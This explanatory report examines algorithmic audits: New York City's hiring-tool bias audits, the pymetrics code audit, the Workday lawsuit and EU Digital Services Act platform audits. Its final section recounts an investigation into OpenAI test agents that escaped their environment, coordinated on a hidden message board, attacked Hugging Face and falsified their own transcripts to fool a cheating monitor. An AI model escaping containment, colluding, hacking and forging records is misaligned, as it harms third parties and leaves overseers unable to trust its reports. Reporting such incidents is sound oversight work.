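At least 10 business days in advance, the employer must also tell candidates who live in the city that it will use the tool and which qualifications or characteristics the tool will assess. Under the rule's express terms, the employer does not have to provide another selection process, so DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) overstates candidates' rights when it describes a right to "opt out" by requesting one.

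The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one, and every day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation. An employer that used an unaudited tool for 30 days could owe up to $44,000, and one that used it for a year could owe up to $546,500. Failing to give required notices can add to the total. Employers and employment agencies, not the vendor that built the tool, are responsible for having it audited.

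### How the impact ratio works

The impact ratio compares each group's chance of selection with that of the most successful group:

Impact ratio = group's selection rate / selection rate of the most-selected group.

In an invented example, 800 people apply for jobs and the software chooses 420 of them for interviews:

| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
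| White men | 200 | 100 | 50% | 0.83 |
| White women | 200 | 120 | 60% | 1.00 |
| Black men | 200 | 120 | 60% | 1.00 |
| Black women | 200 | 80 | 40% | 0.67 |

Overall, the software selects 55% of the men and 50% of the women, so the impact ratio for women is 0.91. It also selects 55% of white applicants and 50% of Black applicants, so the ratio for Black applicants is the same. Only the categories that combine sex and race show how badly Black women do. The city requires auditors to calculate all three sets of ratios, which is one of the rule's best features.

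Federal guidelines have long treated an impact ratio below 0.80 as evidence of discrimination, a convention known as the four-fifths rule. New York City's Local Law 144 uses the same calculation but sets no minimum ratio, so an employer's tool cannot fail the audit. Meta, by contrast, had to keep a set share of its housing ads within limits on variance. The city's guidance confirms that the law requires no action after a bad result. An employer could post a ratio of 0.20 and keep using the tool without violating Local Law 144, though it might well be violating other laws against discrimination.

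When a tool scores applicants instead of selecting them, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median of all applicants. This measure can hide a large difference between groups among the top candidates. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, and half of each group scores above the median. The impact ratio is a perfect 1.00. But if the employer interviews only the top 100, and 90 of them are men, a woman's chance of an interview is one ninth of a man's.

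### What the ratio leaves out

Impact ratios do not measure whether the software picks people who can do the job. A program that chose applicants at random would have ratios close to 1.00, given enough applicants, but would be useless for hiring. A low ratio also does not prove that the software is unfair, since one group of applicants may have had more relevant experience. To judge accuracy or fairness, an auditor would have to compare the scores with later performance at work, which the city does not require.

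The audits also leave out age and disability, because the city took its categories from a federal form on which employers report the race and sex of their staff. Software that rejected every applicant over 50 could therefore do well in the audit. Age would be much easier to add than disability, since employers can often estimate it from a graduation date. Many applicants don't disclose a disability, and a tool that works for a deaf applicant may fail one with a tremor.

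The rule handles small groups poorly. An auditor may leave out the impact ratio of any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. In an audit of 100,000 applicants, that could exclude a group of 1,900, which is large enough for a reliable estimate. Yet one of the city's own examples, with 168 applicants, calculates a ratio for a group of four, where one person changes the selection rate by 25 percentage points. A minimum number of people would make more sense than a minimum percentage. The auditor must still publish an excluded group's size and selection rate, so readers can calculate the missing ratio.

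Auditors can also pool data from several employers that use the same tool, even if the employers are hiring for different kinds of jobs. An employer may rely on the pooled result if it has contributed its own data or has never used the tool. Suppose a group of employers receives 5,000 applications from men and 5,000 from women, and the tool selects 40% of each. Another employer receives 500 from men and 500 from women, and the tool selects 40% of the men but only 20% of the women, so that employer's impact ratio for women is 0.50. In the pooled data, the tool selects 2,200 of 5,500 men and 2,100 of 5,500 women. The pooled ratio is therefore 0.95, and the employer whose ratio was 0.50 may post 0.95 as its own.

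Pooling is useful because a small employer may have too few applicants for a meaningful audit. An employer with enough data could post its own ratio beside the pooled one, but the rule does not require this.

Finally, the audit omits people who have not stated their race or sex. The city forbids auditors to infer either one from other data, such as the surnames and addresses Meta uses to estimate race. This avoids wrong guesses, but if people who decline to answer fare differently from those who answer, the published ratios will be misleading.

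### Why most employers post nothing

*Null Compliance* (2024), by Wright and colleagues, tested the law from a job seeker's position. For the study, 155 student investigators looked for the required documents from 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 (under 5%) and notices to applicants from 13 (just over 3%).

The count does not show whether the other 373 employers broke the law. An employer with no posted audit may not use such software, may use it but give more weight to something else, in which case the law does not apply, or may be violating the law. Each employer decides which of these applies to it and does not have to disclose or explain its decision, so outsiders cannot tell the three cases apart.

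A rough comparison suggests that a lack of software is not the main reason so few employers posted audits. Studies cited in ION Analytics' *NYC AI Audit Law* found that about 75% of large companies use automated tools in hiring. At that rate, about 293 of the 391 employers would have had one, but only 18 posted an audit. The 391 employers may not resemble the companies in the studies, but that would not easily explain such a wide gap. Much of the gap could still be legal, because many of the tools would not meet the city's narrow definition.

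Employers also have a reason to hide bad results. According to Consumer Reports' *New Research*, Wright and colleagues reasoned that employers were more likely to post favorable audits than ones that showed bias. A published impact ratio of 0.60 could attract a lawsuit, so a company's lawyers may advise that breaking Local Law 144 is less risky than obeying it. If employers are withholding unfavorable audits, the posted ones make hiring software look fairer than it is.

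The risk of publishing audit results has probably grown. In December 2025, New York State amended its human rights law to say expressly that an employment practice can be illegal because of its effect, even if nobody intended to discriminate. National Law Review's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use* notes that the state's courts had largely accepted such claims already. The change weakens the legal position of an employer that knows its tool has a low ratio and keeps using it. That should encourage careful employers to fix their tools, but it also gives careless ones another reason not to check theirs for bias.

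The city could require every large employer to declare which hiring software it uses and whether the law covers it. The city could then better tell why an employer had posted no audit, and a false declaration would be much easier to prove than a violation based on a missing web page.

### How the state tested the city's enforcement

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, published an audit of the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025 and called its enforcement ineffective. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the auditors interviewed officials, read the department's procedures, tested its complaint system and rechecked its reviews of employers.

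The department relied mainly on complaints but received only two in two years, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). To find out why, the auditors called 311, the city's general helpline, posing as people with complaints about hiring software. Operators sent only three of the 12 calls to the right place. One told the caller to complain to the employer she was accusing. The calls show that the low number of complaints was poor evidence of compliance, though 12 calls are too few to give a precise failure rate.

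Applicants also have little reason to complain if they don't know that software rejected them. Employers are supposed to tell them in a notice, but an employer that breaks the law may not post one.

The department had also reviewed 32 companies that had published audits and found one problem. The state's auditors reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential violations, which concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and the way companies had posted the results. Nobody had fully investigated these potential violations, and one company may account for several. The comparison shows that the department missed faults in the audits it read, but it does not cover employers that posted nothing.

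This is partly because the city gave enforcement to an agency that was not equipped for it. In June 2025 its commissioner, Vilda Vera Mayuga, told the City Council that her department was not an expert in artificial intelligence or discrimination and had received no new resources for the law (Mayuga (2025), in *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*). The state's auditors found that the department had not consulted the city's technology office, which could have helped, when it reviewed the companies, and had not used its own enforcement workbook.

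### The city's response, and a larger agency in 2026

The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and that it had relied on complaints because its resources were limited. It accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations and part of another. It promised to fix how it handles complaints, consult the technology office, check whether employers renew their audits each year, and ask some employers to demonstrate their tools.

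But Timko and Schmidt report that the agency refused to study why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violations without them, or to fully investigate the potential violations the auditors had found. These refusals undermine its main defense, because an agency that doesn't look for violations, and whose complaint line rarely works, will see little evidence of them whether or not they are common.

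In 2026 the department got a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who had run consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. In September he announced a division of 36 data scientists, technologists and economists to help build cases, according to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This In New York City* (2026). That autumn the department also warned companies against using algorithms in ways that might harm workers or consumers, and proposed a rule to stop companies from escaping liability under consumer protection law by blaming their technology. Its largest settlement that year, $131.5 million from DoorDash, concerned the treatment of delivery workers.

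The department therefore has the technical staff it lacked in 2025. Its staff could recalculate the posted impact ratios from the raw data and ask a random sample of employers that have posted no audit what software they use. Broadening the narrow definition of covered software or setting a threshold for impact ratios would take a new rule or law.

Other states have not followed the city's model closely. When Colorado replaced its AI law in 2026, it dropped the requirement that companies assess their systems' impact and manage the risks, but kept requirements for disclosure, correction of wrong data and, in some cases, human review, according to EPIC. According to Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026), Connecticut's new law requires notices instead of bias audits, but lets courts consider an employer's own tests for bias when someone sues. This gives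 employers a reason to test, but doesn't require them to publish the results.

### What auditors saw inside pymetrics

An earlier audit of hiring software made by pymetrics was much more thorough than New York City requires. The company used machine learning to recommend job candidates to employers. It claimed to test each new model before use against the four-fifths rule, under which the least-selected group's selection rate must be at least 80% of the most-selected group's. It said it retrained any model that failed until it passed.

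In the summer of 2020, a Northeastern University team led by Christo Wilson examined the source code behind that claim. The main question, according to Wilson's page *Algorithm Audits*, was whether the code carried out the test as the company's documents described. The team concluded that it did. Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues published the results in 2021 in *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*.

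Reading the code let the team check how pymetrics produced its models, which a table of impact ratios cannot reveal. But a faithfully executed test can still be a weak one. Suppose that a biased model has a one in five chance of passing on a small test sample by luck. If the developer tries ten such models, and their results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is

1 − 0.8<sup>10</sup> = 89%.

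The developer would then release a biased model in good faith. New York City's method could catch this mistake, because it normally uses data on real applicants. The two kinds of audit would work better together than alone.

The audit's independence was open to dispute because pymetrics paid for it and employed four of the published paper's eight authors. Critics could reasonably doubt that a team would judge a client harshly and then write a paper with its staff. The main defense of the arrangement is that no outsider could have read the code without the company's consent. The audit's narrow question also left less room for favoritism, since another programmer with the same access could check the answer. But pymetrics had agreed to the audit in advance, and a company that expected to fail could have declined.

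The Northeastern researchers would probably count as independent under New York City's definition. They had not built the software, and the rule does not forbid auditors from accepting a fee or publishing with the vendor's staff. Brookings' *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination* concluded from early audits of hiring software that auditing alone would not produce accountability, and called for specific standards and oversight by regulators.

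### Applicants sue Workday

A lawsuit can force a vendor to hand over evidence it would not volunteer. Derek Mobley was repeatedly rejected after applying for more than 150 jobs through Workday, whose hiring software many employers use. In 2023 he sued the company in federal court in California, alleging that its tools discriminated by race, age and disability. Workday denies this.

Workday first argued that employers, not their software supplier, make hiring decisions. In July 2024 the court let the case proceed on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent, because they had allegedly delegated applicant screening to its software. The court rejected a separate argument that Workday was an employment agency, according to National Law Review's *AI Employment Law*. The agent theory could make a vendor liable for its product, whereas Local Law 144 places the duty to audit entirely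 on employers and employment agencies.

In May 2025 the court provisionally allowed the age claim to proceed as a collective action, which other applicants aged 40 and over could choose to join. It reasoned that they were all challenging Workday's system for scoring, sorting, ranking or screening applicants. Akin's *District Court Grants Preliminary Certification of Collective Action for Discrimination Claim* notes that Workday can contest this after discovery, in which each side must give the other relevant documents and data. If employers set up the software differently, Workday can argue that their applicants don't belong in one case. Pooling is again a problem here, since a combined figure could hide much worse results at one employer or make a harmless employer look bad.

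People had until March 7, 2026, to join the lawsuit. Workday had argued that federal age discrimination law does not let job applicants sue over a practice's unequal effects. HR Dive reported that two federal appeals courts elsewhere had agreed, while the California court had rejected that reading in 2017. The judge, Rita Lin, sided with the applicants. In June 2026 she declined to dismiss their claims under California law, and in July she refused to let Workday immediately appeal the age question, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. The case continues in her court, and nobody has yet proved that the software discriminates.

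The lawsuit covers age and disability, which the city's audits omit. The applicants' experts may also be able to examine how the software treated real people. But more than three years of litigation have produced no public measurement of bias. If a higher court accepts Workday's reading of the age law, the federal age claim could fail no matter how unequal the results were. A settlement could also end the case before anyone publishes the data.

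## Yearly audits of large platforms in the European Union

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires much broader audits than New York City's, which check one kind of software for bias by race and sex. Every year the largest online platforms and search engines must hire an outside firm to check whether they meet dozens of duties, from answering users' complaints to assessing the harm their recommendations might do. The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces these duties and can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide revenue. Platforms have published two full rounds of audits and part of a third.

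### Choosing and paying the auditor

Services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of its population, must be audited every year. Article 37 of the Digital Services Act, which Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment* reproduces, requires the platform to pay for the audit, and the platform also chooses the audit firm. The fee cannot depend on the result. The firm must not sell the platform other services related to the audited matters in the 12 months before the audit or the 12 months after it. It may still audit the company's accounts, which gives it another financial reason to keep the client.

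A platform must change auditors after ten consecutive years, but the law sets no minimum term, so it can drop an auditor after one critical report. Meta's 2026 judgment in California guards against this better, because Meta and the states must agree on the auditor.

On paper, auditors have excellent access. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024), which sets detailed rules for the audits, requires platforms to give auditors access to their data, computer systems, test environments, premises and staff. This access includes personal data, which Guidehouse never received when it checked Meta's housing ads. The audits can also cover chatbots built into a platform, though separate EU rules govern the general-purpose AI models behind them.

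### Reasonable assurance and the three opinions

Accountants usually offer one of two levels of assurance. For limited assurance, the auditor does less work and reports only that she saw nothing to suggest a problem. For reasonable assurance, she gathers enough evidence to state that the client complied. The Digital Services Act audits require reasonable assurance, which the Commission defines as "high but not absolute". It gives no percentage, so auditors have interpreted the phrase themselves. *Independent Audit* (2024), FTI Consulting's report on X (formerly Twitter), describes reasonable assurance as a level of comfort "considered adequate given the likely benefits achieved", which is a lower standard than "high".

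The auditor has to consider three risks for each duty. Inherent risk is the chance that a service of this kind breaks the rule in the first place. Control risk is the chance that the platform's own checks miss the problem, and detection risk is the chance that the auditor misses it too. Financial auditors often multiply the three:

Audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk.

If the inherent risk of a breach is 40%, the platform's checks miss half of all breaches and the auditor misses a quarter of those that remain, the chance of an undetected breach is 5%. If the platform's checks miss 80%, the auditor has to cut her miss rate to about 16% to keep that chance at 5%. The chance will be higher if she relies on the platform's records, because she will then tend to miss the same breaches the platform missed.

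For each duty, the auditor's conclusion is "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". The first two both mean that the platform complied. A single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative. FTI's audit of X listed about 80 duties. If a platform had a 99% chance of meeting each one, and the results were independent, its chance of meeting them all would be

0.99<sup>80</sup> = 45%.

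A negative overall opinion is therefore weak evidence that a platform is unusually bad, and the conclusions on particular duties are more informative.

A platform that gets anything less than a positive opinion has one month to write an implementation report. It may reject the auditor's recommendations if it gives reasons and sets out any alternative measures. The auditor cannot require the platform to adopt them, whereas in the United States Meta needs its auditor's approval for its plan to fix a material weakness.

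### How EY audited YouTube's recommendations

Article 34 of the Act requires platforms to assess the "systemic risks" of their services, such as harm to minors or to elections, including risks from the recommender systems that choose what people see. Article 35 requires them to take reasonable and effective measures against those risks. The Commission's regulation requires auditors to judge whether a platform identified the risks properly, and to compare how the platform handled them before and after introducing each measure.

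The accounting firm EY checked these duties in Google's *Independent Audit on YouTube* (2024), which covers August 28, 2023, to May 31, 2024. Holznagel describes the checks in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025). EY inspected the criteria and thresholds YouTube had used to score the probability and severity of each risk. It also read the recommender's documentation and code, and found that the main factors matched those YouTube had disclosed publicly. It concluded from YouTube's written reasoning that the company had properly considered how people might manipulate the service.

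EY concluded that YouTube had complied, but expressed no opinion on the "design, operation, and monitoring of the algorithmic systems". X was the only platform to get a negative conclusion on its risk duties that year, according to *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025).

Comparing the code with the public description was useful, and no outsider could have done it. It showed that YouTube had described its recommender accurately, but not that the recommender was safe. To learn more about safety, EY could have opened accounts for invented 14-year-olds, watched a few dieting videos on each, and counted how many of the next 1,000 recommendations promoted extreme weight loss. Repeating the test after YouTube changed its software would have shown whether the change helped. The Commission's regulation allows tests on live systems, but requires tests only if the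 auditor has "reasonable doubts" or thinks them necessary. Holznagel argues that research, press coverage and whistleblowers had already given auditors ample reason for such doubts, but he found no sign of broad testing in the first reports.

Even a small test can show that a platform's account of its own system is wrong. X told FTI that its form for reporting illegal content worked only inside the EU. FTI tried the form and found that it worked worldwide, which broke no rule.

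### Results of the three rounds

KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) gives the most complete count. KPMG sells these audits, so it has an interest in their reputation, but it took the figures from published reports.

| | First round, 2024 | Second round, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Services audited | 19 | 23 |
| Conclusions that were positive | 72% | 79% |
| Positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
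| Negative | 11% | 6% |

The percentages exclude duties on which auditors reached no conclusion. The figures therefore improve when a platform's result on a duty changes from a failure to no conclusion, even if the platform has fixed nothing. The second round also included four new services, so the table compares two different groups.

Most services got a negative overall opinion. *From regulation to reality*, an article in KPMG's magazine *Compact*, reports that 18 of 19 did in the first round, although a later KPMG chart implies 16. In the second round, 19 of 23 did. Stripchat, a pornographic site, got a fully positive opinion, and Snapchat's was positive with comments. Facebook and Instagram got no overall opinion. The shopping site Temu and the pornographic site XNXX had not published their audits by December 2025.

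The duty platforms failed most often in 2025 was to promptly tell anyone who reports illegal content what the platform decided and how to challenge the decision. Auditors gave a negative conclusion on this duty in 43% of reports, up from 15% the year before. They found no breaches of the rules on recommender systems, which require platforms to disclose the main factors behind their recommendations and offer a feed that does not rely on profiling. Auditors can easily prove that a notice was late or missing, but they need more judgment to decide whether a description of an algorithm is clear enough. KPMG noted that many platforms still said too little about how much weight each factor gets.

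The third round was still incomplete on December 1, 2026, so there are no comparable totals yet. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) describes some firm conclusions from it. Pornhub again refused to check the age of every visitor, arguing that doing so would drive people to less safe sites. FTI rejected that argument and found Pornhub noncompliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row.

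### How far auditors disagree

Auditors can reach the same conclusion after doing very different work. DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits* compared eight platforms on a single duty, to let users declare that a post is advertising. The auditors found all eight compliant, but they interpreted the duty differently, and some tested it more rigorously than others.

Auditors can also give different overall opinions for the same reason. KPMG reports that in 2025 X's auditor reached no negative conclusion on any duty, yet gave a negative overall opinion because the Commission had so many investigations open. Facebook and Instagram were in much the same position, but their auditor gave no overall opinion. Under the Commission's regulation, an overall opinion is negative only if at least one conclusion is negative, so the opinion on X seems to depart from the rule.

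Other contrasts are harder to interpret. Wikipedia was the only service without a negative conclusion in 2024 and had the highest share of negative conclusions in 2025. However, its auditor gave one opinion for each article of the law, and KPMG applied that opinion to every duty within the article, so a single fault could count several times. Stripchat passed everything in the year that Pornhub failed on protecting minors. The two sites may have had different safeguards, or their auditors may have had different standards, and nobody can tell which unless one auditor examines both.

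### Duties that auditors would not judge

In the first round, EY gave no conclusion on 14 of Facebook's duties, and KPMG gave none on six of TikTok's. Both lists included assessing systemic risks and protecting minors. The auditors said that the Commission, which was investigating the platforms, might have evidence they had not seen. Albert traces this practice to guidance from the European Contact Group, an industry body to which EY, Deloitte and KPMG belong. Those three firms performed 17 of the first 19 audits. He suspects that the auditors also feared legal trouble if the Commission later contradicted them.

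Auditors have continued to leave some matters unjudged. In 2026 KPMG declined to judge TikTok's protection of minors, its transparency and its tools for reporting illegal content. Deloitte left seven matters out of its audit of the shopping site Shein.

The law allows for an auditor being unable to reach an opinion, as long as the report explains why. But the auditors' reason is weak, because a regulator may always have evidence that an auditor lacks, and the auditor's job is to judge the evidence she can get. EY wrote that Facebook had cooperated fully. In 2024, FTI reached conclusions during an investigation and simply stated that they did not bind the Commission.

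FTI found that X had not properly assessed how its recommender, content moderation, advertising and use of data affected systemic risks. X said it had a separate assessment of the risks from data, but never produced it. X limited the reach of some borderline posts instead of removing them. It counted this policy only as a safeguard, although leaving the posts up can also create risk.

X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations on these duties, citing the Commission's investigation and uncertainty about the law. It then replaced FTI with BDO, another member of the industry group. The law does not forbid this, and X may have had other reasons for the change, but BDO gave no conclusion wherever the Commission was investigating, including on duties that FTI had found X failing to meet. Appointing auditors for a fixed term of three years, which a platform could end early only with the Commission's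 consent, would make this harder.

### Whether the audits caught what X was fined for

On December 5, 2025, the Commission fined X €120 million, its first penalty under the Act. *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision* (Pingen, 2026) summarizes the breaches. X sold the blue checkmarks that had once marked accounts verified by Twitter. This deceived users and exposed them to impersonation scams. X's public archive of advertisements was unreliable and hard to search. X also obstructed researchers who were entitled to public data.

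The Commission did not learn of any of this from the audits. According to the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 5.12.2025* (2025), the Commission opened its case on December 18, 2023, and sent X its preliminary findings on July 12, 2024. The first auditor, FTI, began work in March 2024, after the case had opened, and finished on August 26, after the preliminary findings had been sent.

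X defended itself by citing one audit's conclusions about its advertising archive, which suggests that they were at least partly favorable, but the Commission still found a breach. FTI noticed that X seemed to enforce its rules differently for verified accounts, but that is a separate problem from misleading users about what the checkmark means. FTI's most serious criticisms concerned X's risk assessments, which the Commission had not yet ruled on when it fined X. BDO's audit did not help with the three breaches because the Commission was already investigating them.

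The Commission's next two fines fit the same pattern. It fined Temu €200 million in May 2026 and AliExpress €550 million in July (Jahangir, 2026, *EU Turns to Online Marketplaces After Record AliExpress Fine*). Temu had published no audit by the end of 2025. The AliExpress fine concerned how the company assessed and handled the risk of illegal products, and its first auditor, KPMG, had given no opinion on those duties.

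The Commission's own tests of AliExpress show what an audit could have found. The Brussels Times' *EU fines AliExpress €550m as moderation failures leave users at risk* reported that many illegal products were recommended or advertised to shoppers before AliExpress effectively removed them, and that many stayed online for weeks after the company detected them. AliExpress called the €550m fine disproportionate and said it did not account for recent improvements. By 2026 its auditor was FTI, which wrote that the company "has not demonstrated that its mitigation measures were sufficiently effective". The auditor and the Commission now agreed, but FTI's report came out months after the fine.

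These three cases can't show how many faults the audits led platforms to fix before the Commission had to act. The fall in negative conclusions may be partly due to such fixes. But the Commission relied on its own investigations for the most serious breaches so far.

### How researchers get data

Article 40 of the Act gives researchers two ways to obtain data without being hired by a platform. A qualified researcher applies directly to the platform for public data, such as posts and view counts. She applies to a national regulator for internal data. The regulator vets her and her project and, if it approves, can require the platform to provide the data. The project must concern systemic risks in the EU or the measures against them.

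Researchers choose their own questions and don't work for the platform, so they are more independent than its auditor. But they see only the data they request, while an auditor can question staff and inspect code. Researchers also depend on platforms to process their applications fairly. The Commission objected that X had interpreted the eligibility rules too narrowly, set low limits on data and forbidden researchers to collect public data themselves. X had 90 working days to correct this, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*.

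NetLab UFRJ's *X/Twitter* describes one such application. The lab, at the Federal University of Rio de Janeiro, asked X for data in October 2025, and X refused in December without giving a reason. X and the Commission had disagreed about whether a researcher's location matters, so X may have thought a Brazilian lab ineligible. But an applicant who gets no explanation cannot correct or challenge the decision.

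In the 2025 audits, no auditor gave any platform a negative conclusion on researchers' access. The audits appeared within weeks of the fine on X for obstructing that access. KPMG attributes the lack of firm results partly to limited testing and ongoing investigations. An auditor could cheaply test whether a platform meets its duty to provide access by taking a random sample of refused applications and checking whether each refusal was lawful.

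### Who writes the standard

Many of the Act's duties use words such as "timely" and "frequently". Under the Commission's regulation, auditors should base their criteria on the benchmarks the platform already uses. Facebook, for example, interprets "without undue delay" as 72 hours when handling complaints. It treats a user as "frequently" posting illegal content after seven violations in a year, and then blocks the user in the country concerned for 24 hours. EY's contract for the Facebook audit excluded opinions on legal interpretation. Holznagel found no instance of EY telling Facebook that one of its definitions was too weak.

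An audit like this tests whether the platform follows its own policy. If Facebook had defined "without undue delay" as 30 days, the audit would have been easier to pass. The regulation makes this problem worse, because when a platform meets its own benchmark and the auditor has remarks about that benchmark, the conclusion should be "positive with comments", which still counts as compliance. Holznagel replies that auditors can use a platform's benchmarks to measure compliance but must still decide what the law requires. His reading fits the Act's purpose better, because Article 37 requires auditors to assess whether the platform obeyed the law.

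The Commission found that AliExpress had relied on a single figure that did not properly measure how well its moderation kept illegal products from appearing or returning. An auditor could have confirmed that the figure was accurate and still learned little about what shoppers saw.

*Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024) warned that platforms might choose auditors with easy benchmarks. X's move to BDO is consistent with that warning. AliExpress, by contrast, replaced an auditor that gave no opinion on its risk duties with one that criticized its safeguards.

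The best defense of the system is that standards take several rounds to develop. The public knows Facebook's definitions because EY recorded them in its audit report, which the Act required Meta to publish. Critics can now argue that seven violations is too many. The Commission issued guidelines on protecting minors in July 2025, and in 2026 most companies compared their practices with them. According to the European Board for Digital Services (2026), which brings together the national regulators, the Commission has also committed to drafting guidelines on advertising archives, one of the subjects of the X decision.

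In both examples, however, the improvement came more from the Commission's guidance than from repeated audits. Repeated audits have not made the platforms' reports easier to compare, either. Scott and Jahangir found that Meta had merged its risk assessments for Facebook and Instagram, cutting their length by 45%, and that Meta, TikTok and several others had changed how they scored risks. A drop from "high" to "medium" may therefore reflect a safer platform or only a new scale. The Commission could prevent this ambiguity by requiring any platform that changes its scale to rescore the previous year's risks on the new one.

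## The outside investigation of OpenAI's agents in 2026

In the summer of 2026, three outsiders examined OpenAI in response to an incident, unlike the European auditors who examine large platforms every year. That July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills left their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. (An agent is an AI model that uses software tools to carry out a task on its own.) OpenAI took about a week to realize that the attackers were its own agents.

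OpenAI then asked METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, and Redwood Research, which studies how to keep such models under control, to investigate how the agents had behaved. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood conducted the investigation. They published their findings on August 26, 2026, the same day as OpenAI's own report.

### The terms of the inquiry

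METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) sets out the terms:

| Subject | Terms |
|---|---|
| Time on site | Six days over three visits between July 29 and August 16; the original plan was two days |
| Questions | Seven, covering the models, their instructions, actions and reasoning, any concealment or collaboration, and whether the test itself contributed |
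| Dates covered | June 26 to July 13 |
| Main model | No access |
| Records | No direct access to OpenAI's systems, but the investigators could ask for data |
| Staff | Conversations with nine OpenAI researchers |
| Publication | OpenAI could remove any non-public information except the general scope and terms |
| Money | No payment, but free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000 |

Under the agreement, the investigators could not assess OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the break-in, OpenAI's own investigation or its planned fixes. They also could not cover what agents had done in training since May, or inside OpenAI's systems after July 13.

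METR had wanted a broader inquiry. The Decoder reported that METR had urged independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents, and on July 28, the day before the agreement, it published a proposal for them. Six of the agreement's seven questions resemble ones in that proposal, and OpenAI asked for the seventh, about the test. But the agreement did not cover whether the incident was part of a pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, or how training had produced the behavior.

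Forlini (2026) wrote in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI had limited the investigators to the period from July 7 to July 13. The investigators' report gives the start date as June 26, but almost all the records they read date from July 7 or later, so the difference mattered little in practice.

The lack of access to the main model mattered more, because the investigators could read what its agents had done but could not test whether it would behave differently with an easier task or clearer instructions. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model, and that its own researchers could not use it either. This was a sensible precaution after an attack, but it ruled out the best way to test what had caused the attack.

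Data and computing power can sometimes make up for a lack of access. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) simulated audits with different amounts of access, data and computing power. Data and computing power mattered more than access to a model's internal workings for measuring unfairness between two groups, but access was decisive for detecting whether a developer had reported a false response. The models in those two tests were far simpler than OpenAI's agents, so the results are only a rough guide. OpenAI gave the investigators plenty of data and computing power, which were better suited to finding out what the agents had done than why they had done it.

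### How two more visits changed the findings

On the first visit, OpenAI gave the investigators about 80 transcripts and then about 200 more. Each transcript records one agent's actions and the reasoning it wrote as it worked. OpenAI had selected them by searching for signs of a break-in, so the investigators could not tell what the search had missed.

The investigators tested how much of the relevant activity their transcripts covered by drawing 100 random messages from an unauthorized message board the agents had used to communicate. Fifteen concerned the attack, but the investigators could trace only three of those to an agent in the transcripts. OpenAI ran a larger version of the test and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

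OpenAI then supplied about 1,200 transcripts, this time selected by a simple text search. The investigators already had some of them. They drew another 100 messages and found the likely author of 99, so they could be 95% confident that agents outside their data had written fewer than about 5% of the messages.

This test of completeness is one of the inquiry's best features, because the investigators did not have to take the company's word that they had seen nearly everything. Guidehouse had no such check on Meta's samples of housing-ad audiences. The extra data also changed the findings. The investigators learned only on the third visit that agents had falsified some of their own records, so an inquiry that ended after the planned two days would have missed this.

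### What the investigators found

About 1,200 agents used the message board, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. The first figure is more reliable because it comes from a text search for the board's address, which found 1,196 transcripts and which anyone with the files could repeat. The second depends on an AI model's judgment of what each agent was doing, and the investigators did not publish an error rate for it. It also includes agents that only helped to prepare the attack, for example by looking for passwords.

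The report also does not give the exact number of agents OpenAI had launched, which is needed to estimate how often such agents misbehave. It gives only a minimum of tens of thousands, and OpenAI removed some quantities as trade secrets. The share of agents that joined the attack would be 3.5% if OpenAI had launched 20,000, but less than 1% if it had launched 90,000.

The investigators were less sure why the agents attacked. An AI model labeled the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It labeled 97 as wanting information about the program that would score their work, and 89 as wanting solutions or records of other attempts. It classified the first as the main motive for about 60% of the agents and the second for about 30%. The investigators had no time to check these labels carefully, and thought the two motives often overlapped.

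Agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task, but this rarely stopped them. A search of all the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered alerting a person, and none that did.

### Records that the agents had falsified

At least 96 transcripts, or about 7%, contained false entries. Some entries showed a different command from the one the computer ran, and others showed a result that had not occurred. The agents were trying to fool an automated scorer that they wrongly believed would read their transcripts for signs of cheating.

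The OpenAI system under investigation had itself altered the evidence, whereas auditors usually worry that a system's owner will do so. Every false entry the investigators found was a small, obvious test, such as a command to print one word that seemed to print another, but obvious fakes are also the easiest to find. The AI search that found the 96 transcripts missed several other cases, so the true number of cases is probably higher.

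METR could not rule out more convincing forgeries. The best argument against them is that agents would probably have made some middling attempts between their first crude tests and a perfect forgery, and the investigators found none. The investigators also noticed no messages in which agents said they had succeeded, though they did not search thoroughly. Agents did falsify new entries, but the investigators found no case in which an agent had changed an earlier entry in the transcripts they were given, so Cybersecurity Dive went too far in reporting that agents had worked out how to "spoof, edit or delete" their transcripts.

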